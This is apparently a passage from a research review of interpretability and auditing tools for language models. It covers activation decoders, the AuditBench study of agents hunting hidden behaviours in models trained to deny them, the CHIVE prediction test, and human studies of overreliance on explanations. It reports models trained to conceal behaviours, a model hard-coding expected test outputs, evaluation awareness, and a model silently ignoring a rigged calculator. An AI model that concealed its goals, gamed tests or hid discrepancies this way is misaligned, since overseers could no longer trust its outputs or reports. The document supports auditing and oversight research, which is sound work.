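The researchers tested some of the other claims by changing the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". This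 is reasonable evidence that the rabbit was part of the model's plan for the rhyme, although some completions were garbled.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions that referred to the model being in an evaluation when its answer never mentioned one. Nobody knows what the model "believed", but such descriptions should be more common under some conditions. They read 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. The rate was 4% for transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday coding sessions and more than 5% for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the models' answers never mentioned being in a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate.

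However, the method missed some clear cases. In an evaluation that gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's answers mentioned the test more often than the descriptions of its internal activity did. Even descriptions for tokens right next to an explicit mention of the test left it out. When a description omits something, that is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't represented it.

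The tool also requires a lot of computing and reading. Training it for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description is about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. A transcript of that length would produce 5 million tokens of description, or roughly 3.75 million words. The descriptions are easier to read than a graph, but reading them all would take about 250 hours at 250 words a minute.

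### What a model can put into words

All these decoders assume that words can express what an activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues investigated how far that is true, using a new version of the logit lens. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, and then read the activation as before:

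lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Because the method averages over many contexts, the words at the top of the list are ones that the activation tends to make the model more likely to write, even if the model doesn't write them in the current context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When it read code with a bug in it, the list showed that it had detected the bug.

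Gurnee and colleagues conclude that only a small part of a model's internal activity takes this form, and that the model uses it for particular kinds of work. When they suppressed this part, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning when it had to work without writing out the steps. They compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain, but they take no position on whether language models have experiences.

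This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants explanations, because the part of a model's activity that affects deliberate reasoning seems to be the part that words describe best. The discouraging part is that most of the features lie outside it. If max and min affect Gemma's range through an automatic habit of reading code, a tool that lists words might show nothing unusual. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and it produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

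### Checking one tool against another

Because each tool fails in its own way, agreement between two of them is stronger evidence than a clear result from one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could compare tools when they studied why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its own software. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention that the calculator had returned a different number.

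The natural-language descriptions suggested that Claude had computed 491 before using the calculator and had then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the calculator's result. The two tools work in mostly different ways, so they are unlikely to produce the same false explanation.

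The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to hide it. The graph could confirm where the 491 came from, but it provided no evidence about whether the model had registered the mismatch or planned to hide it.

Interventions show that features, groups of features and descriptions can each pick out something that affects a model's output, and random features do much worse. They don't show that any of these displays is complete, or that an untested label or sentence is true. Good reconstruction scores also don't show whether these tools help an investigator find the cause of a behaviour sooner.

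## Tests with AI investigators in place of human users

Researchers can test whether a tool helps someone investigate a model by giving the tool to an investigator agent, an AI system that uses tools to find out how another model behaves and why. The agent investigates the same models with and without the tool, and the difference in its success rate is called the tool's uplift.

Earlier tests of this kind used people. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. But a team that has learned the answer can't take the same test again, and few people have the skills to take it. An AI agent starts each run with no memory of the last, so an experimenter can repeat the test hundreds of times and change only the tool. The test also resembles exploration more closely than grading a finished explanation does, because the agent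 has to decide what to ask, read the result and choose what to try next.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

The largest test of this kind, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. The researchers trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another responds to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The researchers implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

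The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under study in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The experiment had 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total, far more than human auditors could practically complete.

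The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool had a second model write a batch of varied prompts, ran the model under study on all of them and returned the results. Two other tools that worked the same way came next, with 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write the prompts for these three techniques itself, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat alone.

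The tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

The test is generous because the agent gets ten guesses. A person who received the agent's list would still have to work out which guess was right, and in 42% of runs with the best tool, none was. The test could also be unfair to the agent, because Llama has odd behaviors of its own, and finding one of those counted as a failure.

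The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 made the agent worse. An average over all 56 models is therefore a poor guide to how a tool would perform on a model whose training is unknown.

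Sheshadri and colleagues found that a bug in the training data had taught some models to continue past their own answer and invent the user's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The figures above come from the repeated experiments.

### From a tool's output to a correct guess

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used a quicker test, in which a model read a tool's output once and guessed the behaviour from it. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

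One problem was that the agent underused its tools. It never tried the prompting technique in two thirds of the runs that offered one. When it did use one, it often chose inputs that produced the same output the model would have given anyway. Having a second model write the prompts removed this problem, which explains much of the difference between 35% and 58%.

Tools also distracted the agent. One tool supplied summaries of 50 ready-made test conversations, most from scenarios about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them, and half of these readers used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They succeeded in 30.9% of runs, less often than agents with chat alone. The honesty tool caused a similar problem, because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, and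 the agent then investigated those.

In other runs the agent had the evidence it needed but didn't form the right hypothesis. For the model that faked its programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the solutions worked. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The conversation summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

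Yet the same kind of evidence sometimes made a large difference. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with the best prompting tool. The feature list helped because it gave the agent a topic to question the model about until the pattern appeared.

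### Predicting the effect of an edit

AuditBench covers only behaviours that researchers put into a model. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues used behaviours that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE, is the one that found the randomNum error, and it has four steps:

1. Sample. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
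2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same throughout the investigation.
3. Investigate. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour has changed.
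4. Verify. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

An investigation for the evaluation cost about $1.90 in Claude fees. Karvonen and colleagues find the resulting explanations often compelling but expect many of them to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use the measured results of the experiments, not the explanations, as the correct answers for the test.

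Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit shifted the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it shifted it by at most 15. Leaving out the results in between makes random variation unlikely to decide a label. The false claims are plausible because the investigating agent chose to test each idea. One false claim concerned removing the rest of the animation script from the randomNum prompt, which moved the error rate only from about 87% to 93%.

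The researchers then removed claims if the mechanism was vague, the edit changed several things at once or another agent couldn't reproduce the result. They also balanced the numbers of true and false claims before the last two checks. For Gemma-3-27B, these steps reduced the number of claims from 4,433 to 1,294.

In the test, a predictor reads the original conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. It works either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the chance, for Gemma, that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

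| Predictor's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn the result by allowing more tool calls, returning descriptions for more tokens and restoring all the claims they had removed. They also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, but the tools still didn't help.

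### What the tools' outputs left out

The predictors did take the tools into account. With Opus 4.8, adding the natural-language autoencoder changed the verdict on 16% of the true claims (those whose edit changed the behaviour) and 10% of the false ones. Most of these changes were towards "this edit will make no difference". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so overall accuracy changed little.

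Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's descriptions to find out why. To predict the effect of an edit, a reader needs to know that something in the prompt causes the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both but not the connection between them. They stated the cause outright for only 3 of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, or 0.6%. Using descriptions of every token in the conversation raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of tokens doesn't explain the low rate.

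Weaker clues were more common. A judge that didn't know the answers found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But combining the clues with the prediction based only on the conversation improved the score by just 0.001, so the clues seem to repeat what an attentive reader could already see.

Descriptions helped the predictor in one example from earlier runs and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor estimated how likely Gemma was to stop recommending MiniLM if the prompt stated that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. This was correct, as Gemma still recommended MiniLM after the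 edit.

In the other example, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. Without the descriptions, it had found the name elsewhere in the prompt.

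### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as training data. After a model answers, it receives a claim about how an edit would change its behaviour and learns to reply yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims from investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 claims from its investigations of itself.

Neither model practised on planted hints, so hints provided a test of whether the training carried over. In one version, a user described a personal conflict and gave an opinion about who was in the wrong. The other used hints in multiple-choice questions, like those of Hase and Potts. Half of the 300 cases in each test were answers that the hint had changed, so accuracy is the average of two rates:

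accuracy = (share of influenced answers identified + share of uninfluenced answers cleared) ÷ 2

The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's rounded error rates. The last column gives the accuracy of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training.

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
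| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model replied yes to nearly everything and the large one seldom did, so their replies gave little information about their own answers. Training improved the results in every row, but the errors remained lopsided. The large model still identified only 11% of the answers that the user's opinion had changed. The small model wrongly attributed to the hint 53% of the multiple-choice answers that the hint hadn't influenced.

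The trained models did better on new claims from CHIVE itself. On the scale from the earlier table, both came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on every set, including one built from a different source of conversations. When the researchers restored the claims they had removed, the trained models scored slightly higher than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. Most of this advantage came from behaviours with vague causes.

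This doesn't mean the models had learned to observe their own processing. To test that, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, then both on the same claims about Llama. A model that could draw on information about itself that no outsider has should predict its own behaviour better than the other model does, but neither model did. Earlier studies with planted hints disagree on this point, and one of them found an advantage with the same pair of models.

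A yes-or-no prediction has little practical value when anyone can run the edit instead. A written explanation would be more useful because it could suggest a cause the reader hadn't considered, but training models to write them gave mixed results. When the large model was asked why it had given an answer, its accuracy at citing the hint only when the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%. The small model didn't improve. In the test with users' opinions, the small model learned to cite the hint in 84% of cases where it had changed the answer and 82% of cases where it hadn't, so its explanations gave almost no evidence of whether the hint was responsible. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

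### Why the two studies differ on internal tools

In AuditBench, internal tools raised investigator agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the four groups of models. The models in this group had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Barez and colleagues' claim that current internal tools bring no clear gains to investigator agents, for which they cite CHIVE, is therefore too broad.

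Part of the difference comes from the behaviours. An implanted behaviour often shows up in a model's activations as something out of place. In the Taboo game, for example, an investigator can look for an active concept that nothing in the conversation refers to. In CHIVE, the cause is something in the prompt, such as the name of a parameter, so it doesn't stand out when a tool lists it. The investigator lacks the connection between that cause and the behaviour.

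The way researchers implant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. Even so, the success of activation oracles and other internal tools varied greatly between training methods. Habits mixed into a model's ordinary training were often harder to detect than those added afterwards, and habits that one model learned from another's answers were usually harder still.

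The usual methods may therefore make internal tools look better than they are, but they can also make them look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that implanting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities. Among 19 models from the previous study's collection, the logit lens revealed the habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In a different collection, a model trained to give one-word decisions could no longer give any reasons for them when asked, which made it harder to investigate by chat. A tool's score can reflect such damage as well as the tool's quality.

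The two studies also set different tasks. In AuditBench, an agent has to find an unknown behaviour, and a list of features can help by suggesting where to look. In CHIVE, the predictor is given the behaviour and a possible cause, and has to judge whether the cause is real. A tool that is only good for suggesting ideas could therefore help with the first task but not the second.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the first of these is very useful when the behaviour is already known. They took four cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested a cause, including the one where Claude ignored a rigged calculator. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which both predate the paper that reported the cases, and asked for five possible causes. For both models in every case, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of samples. In the calculator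 case, it was the first guess every time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. The result also doesn't apply to searches like those in AuditBench, where the behaviour is unknown.

Across the studies, experiments on the input were more useful than readings of activations. The best tools in AuditBench worked by trying many prompts, and CHIVE gets its correct answers by editing prompts.

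### Limits of the prediction test

CHIVE's predictors could read the model's activations but could not change them or edit the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues had to impose this rule because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and changing the activations would nearly reveal it. The rule excludes activation patching and the other interventions that provide the best evidence about causes inside a model. It also leaves the highest achievable score unknown, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

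All three tools describe what activations contain. An attribution graph, which traces influences instead, might show the missing connections, but the study didn't test one. The researchers also suggest that the connections may be in the activations, where better tools could find them.

They regard the test as a substitute for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being in an evaluation changed a model's behaviour. Failure on the test's easier questions suggests failure on these harder ones but doesn't prove it, because the test includes only frequent behaviours whose cause a clean edit can isolate. A suspicion of being tested may have no such cause in the prompt, yet it might stand out in the activations, as implanted behaviours do.

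### Whether an agent's failure predicts a person's

*ConSim* (2025) used language models in place of users to evaluate explanations. It argues that this allows much larger experiments and cites evidence that the conclusions tend to agree with those of human studies, but it doesn't claim that language models can replace people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers of an AI service agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and its subtitle calls the simulated customers "unreliable proxies". This is only indirect evidence about investigator agents, because playing a customer is a different task from investigating a model.

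Hong and Roth provide a closer comparison, because both people and language models predicted a model's answers with and without its explanations. With the explanations, the accuracy of 28 people rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The stronger language model gained an average of about 15 points and the weaker one about 31, though these averages cover a wider set of explanations, so they aren't directly comparable with the gain for people. On the questions that people also answered, people and the language model made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In this study, a test with language models alone would have greatly overstated how much the explanations helped people.

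Whether people would fail in the same way as an AI investigator probably depends on why the investigator failed. If a tool's output doesn't contain the connection between a cause and a behaviour, a human reader can't find it either, so CHIVE's 0.6% is a concern for human users as well as AI investigators. Underusing a tool or misreading its output depends more on the agent. AuditBench's investigator was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use tools well. An experienced auditor might also have seen immediately what a feature about programming formats implied.

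Compared with AI investigators, people are at the greatest disadvantage in reading. A predictor in CHIVE could request up to 160 descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder for a single claim. If a tool doesn't help an agent that can read all of them, it is unlikely to help a person who stops after the first few.

The opposite error is possible with beginners. Opus 4.8 predicts well from the conversation alone, partly because it can follow code and recognise familiar mistakes, so a tool can add less. Someone who can't read code predicts less well from the conversation and might learn something from a description that is redundant for Opus, but they would also be less able to tell when the description was wrong.

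## Experiments with people who read explanations

Tests with AI readers can't replace experiments with people, because Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far less from a model's explanations than language models did. Some experiments with people test whether readers understand how a model produced its text, others whether they can predict its answers to new questions, and others whether they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting a wrong answer from an AI system. In the controlled experiments below, participants read explanations prepared in advance and could not question the model about them.

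### Which sentence changed a later one

People who treat a chain of thought as a record of the model's thinking assume they can see which sentences led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this assumption on chains of thought that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote for 15 school arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence, left the rest of the text in place, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, they counted the deleted sentence as having influenced it. The models always picked the most probable next token, so random variation could not explain a change.

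Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded everything in between. They checked 200 of the sentences by hand and found every judgement accurate.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. Random guessing would get 25% right. Participants averaged 29%, and the best scored 48%. They spent a median of 44 seconds on a question, and the top half earned a bonus, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. Participants who took longer did no better, nor did those with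 a scientific background or experience with AI.

Pooling the participants' answers helped only a little. The most popular answer was correct for 40% of the questions, and also for 40% of the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed.

Participants scored much higher on DeepSeek's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). Guessing would give about 25%, so the lower score on Qwen's texts suggests that participants followed a rule that led them to the wrong sentences. However, there were only about 25 questions per model, and the choice of questions may account for part of the difference.

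One question suggests what the rule might be. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | A remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A summary of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
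| D | A proposal to start by understanding the components |

The correct answer is C, although B is the natural choice because it is the only option that contains the number. Without C, the model starts a different sentence, "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B doesn't have this effect, probably because the model can still get the number, the length of a sprint, from the problem itself. C contains no facts about James, but it introduces a breakdown of the problem, and listing the facts one at a time is a normal way to begin one.

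Deleting C may have changed only what the model wrote next, not how it solved the problem. Levy and colleagues told the judge to compare each sentence's meaning and its role in the solution, so a simple rewording should not count as a change, but a different order still could. Without C, the model might mention the 60 metres a sentence later and still multiply 3 by 3 by 60 to get 540. Because they compared only the next sentence, their test can't show whether the calculation or the final answer depended on C. Also, because the model always picks the most probable token, a tiny shift can swap two almost equally likely continuations, and the method then records a full influence.

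Other questions involve more than order. In one, the model calculates that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants attributed this to the sentence that calculated the discounted price, but it depended on the opening remark, "Okay, let's see." Without that remark, the model went straight to its conclusion. Few readers would guess this, since checking a result is part of solving a problem.

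The objection therefore narrows the finding but doesn't refute it. Readers were poor at identifying which sentences influenced the model, though they may have understood the arithmetic. A stricter test would let the model finish its answer after each deletion and ask people which deletions would change the result. This test would need harder problems, because the models solved all of these and would probably still solve most of them with a sentence missing.

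### Predicting the model's next answer

Readers who can't reconstruct a model's process may still learn how it tends to answer. Hong and Roth tested this with students, most of whom used language models often. The students saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a changed version, first without GPT-4's explanation and later with it. Their accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

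The results varied with the way the researchers had changed the question:

| Changed question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A condition reversed in an "if" clause | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
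| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

On questions with a reversed condition, people predicted GPT-4's answers less accurately than a coin flip would, even with the explanation. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that the statuettes have the wrong shape and weight, that the game would damage them, and that they are meant to honour acting. In the changed question, someone had altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. The alteration removes the first reason but leaves the other two, so a reader can't tell how GPT-4 will answer.

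The students also wrote down how they had made each prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. They made predictions worse when they contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would also judge police work to be dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

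Every student saw the questions first without explanations and then again with them. Familiarity alone could have raised their confidence, and perhaps their accuracy, in the second round. A control group that saw the questions twice without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

The gains for the two AI judges, which averaged about 15 and 31 points, have a different problem. The students had to guess even when they had no idea, but the judges could decline, and Hong and Roth counted declining as a wrong prediction. The table shows the judges' results when they read GPT-4's chains of thought and predicted its answers to questions that GPT-4 had written. The last row is calculated as if they had flipped a coin instead of declining.

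| | GPT-3.5 as judge, without → with | GPT-4.1 as judge, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it made a prediction | 57% → 91% | 77% → 92% |
| Accuracy when it made a prediction | 84% → 88% | 86% → 88% |
| Accuracy overall, declined questions counted as wrong | 48% → 81% | 66% → 81% |
| Accuracy overall with coin flips | 69% → 85% | 78% → 85% |

With coin flips, the gains would shrink from 33 to 16 points and from 15 to 7. Just over half of each reported gain therefore came from the judges' greater willingness to predict. Both reduced gains are still larger than the students' 2 points.

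Hong and Roth also measured anchoring, the tendency to predict that a model will repeat its first answer. When GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's explanations, it predicted a repeat 2 to 10 percentage points less often, depending on the type of question. When GPT-4's first answer had been wrong, the drop was as large as 30 points. Hong and Roth see this as a useful correction. But the task was to predict GPT-4's answers, right or wrong, and a model that is wrong about one question may well be wrong about a similar one. Less anchoring is therefore an improvement only if the new predictions match GPT-4's answers more often. Hong and Roth measured anchoring only in the judges, although many students also wrote that they expected the same answer again, a strategy the instructions had suggested for similar questions.

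The students read only GPT-4's explanations. That model was released in March 2023, so the results may not apply to the explanations that current models write.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Most people who read an explanation want to know whether to believe the model's answer, not to predict the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied this decision in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three source links, or with both.

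Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the supporting details that a chatbot usually gives with its answer. They don't assume that these details describe how the model arrived at the answer.

The first two columns of figures below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The other two show how often their own answers would be right if Theta were right 50% or 90% of the time. These come from

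accuracy = p × (agreement with right answers) + (1 − p) × (1 − agreement with wrong answers)

where p is the share of Theta's answers that are right.

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | User's accuracy, p = 0.5 | User's accuracy, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
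| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the reduction from sources alone.

The best design depends on how often the system is right. Sources alone gave the best results when the system was right 50% of the time, but at 90%, sources with an explanation would do better, because users would lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate system the same way, which may not be true. Someone who always agreed with the 90% accurate system would score 90%, well above any figure in the last column.

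When shown only an answer, participants agreed more often if it was wrong than if it was right, probably because of the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more likely.

Participants rated explanations for wrong answers about as highly as explanations for right ones. They scored how well Theta had justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.47 on a similar scale.

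Some explanations contained evidence against their own answers. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Readers agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself in this way and 83.3% of the time when it did not, so contradictions seem to make some readers more cautious. This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions arose by accident, in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

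Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a link to a source, and 45 opened at least one every time links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open any. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources chatbots provide.

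### Evidence on the same page

People may check evidence more often if it takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the full results of the fact-checking experiment from Sun's thesis, which put the evidence in the same window as the AI system's verdict. They recruited 208 people online and showed each person eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a verdict of true or false from Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, and its certainty as a percentage. Two documents the model had used were one click away. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

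One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a control group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation quoted a passage about how a windmill on a good site could repay that energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation listed phrases that agreed or conflicted, for example matching "expended to" in a document with "invested in building" in the claim. Some participants found this kind of explanation confusing.

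| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Cited the evidence as a basis for the decision | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Cited the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |

The groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often people used the verdict. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can also see the evidence. The apparent conflict with the results for Theta may not be real. People who read explanations of the verdict used wrong verdicts 4.0 percentage points more often than the control group, and Theta's explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points when there were no sources. With only about 280 decisions on wrong verdicts in each group,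 Warren and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The lower rates of reliance in this experiment also have several possible causes. Theta's users had to choose between two answers, while these participants could postpone the decision by asking for more research. The explanations referred to particular passages in the documents, which made them easier to check. The researchers had also designed the task to draw attention to the AI system. In early trials, when people had no time limit and judged the claims themselves, they often read the documents and ignored the system.

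Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants cited the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence more and the explanations less, although these correlations were weak. The experiment had no group without access to the documents, so it can't show how much the evidence improved people's decisions.

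The documents had no named sources, and participants complained about this. Some judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics, which a misleading document can also include.

### Highlighted words

Readers usually see input attribution as highlighted words. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) tested this format with BERT, which has about 335 million parameters and is much older and smaller than current large language models. BERT answered questions by selecting a phrase from a short text, and 136 participants judged whether its answers were right. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong.

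Some participants saw highlights from integrated gradients or from conservative LRP, a method that traces the model's output score back through its layers to the input words. Others saw words that people had highlighted to explain an answer, or just the answer highlighted. The machine highlights were scattered across the text and overlapped with the human ones by only about 22% to 24%, even when the person's answer and BERT's were both right or both wrong. To make the machine highlights easier to read, the researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, roughly the number that people had highlighted.

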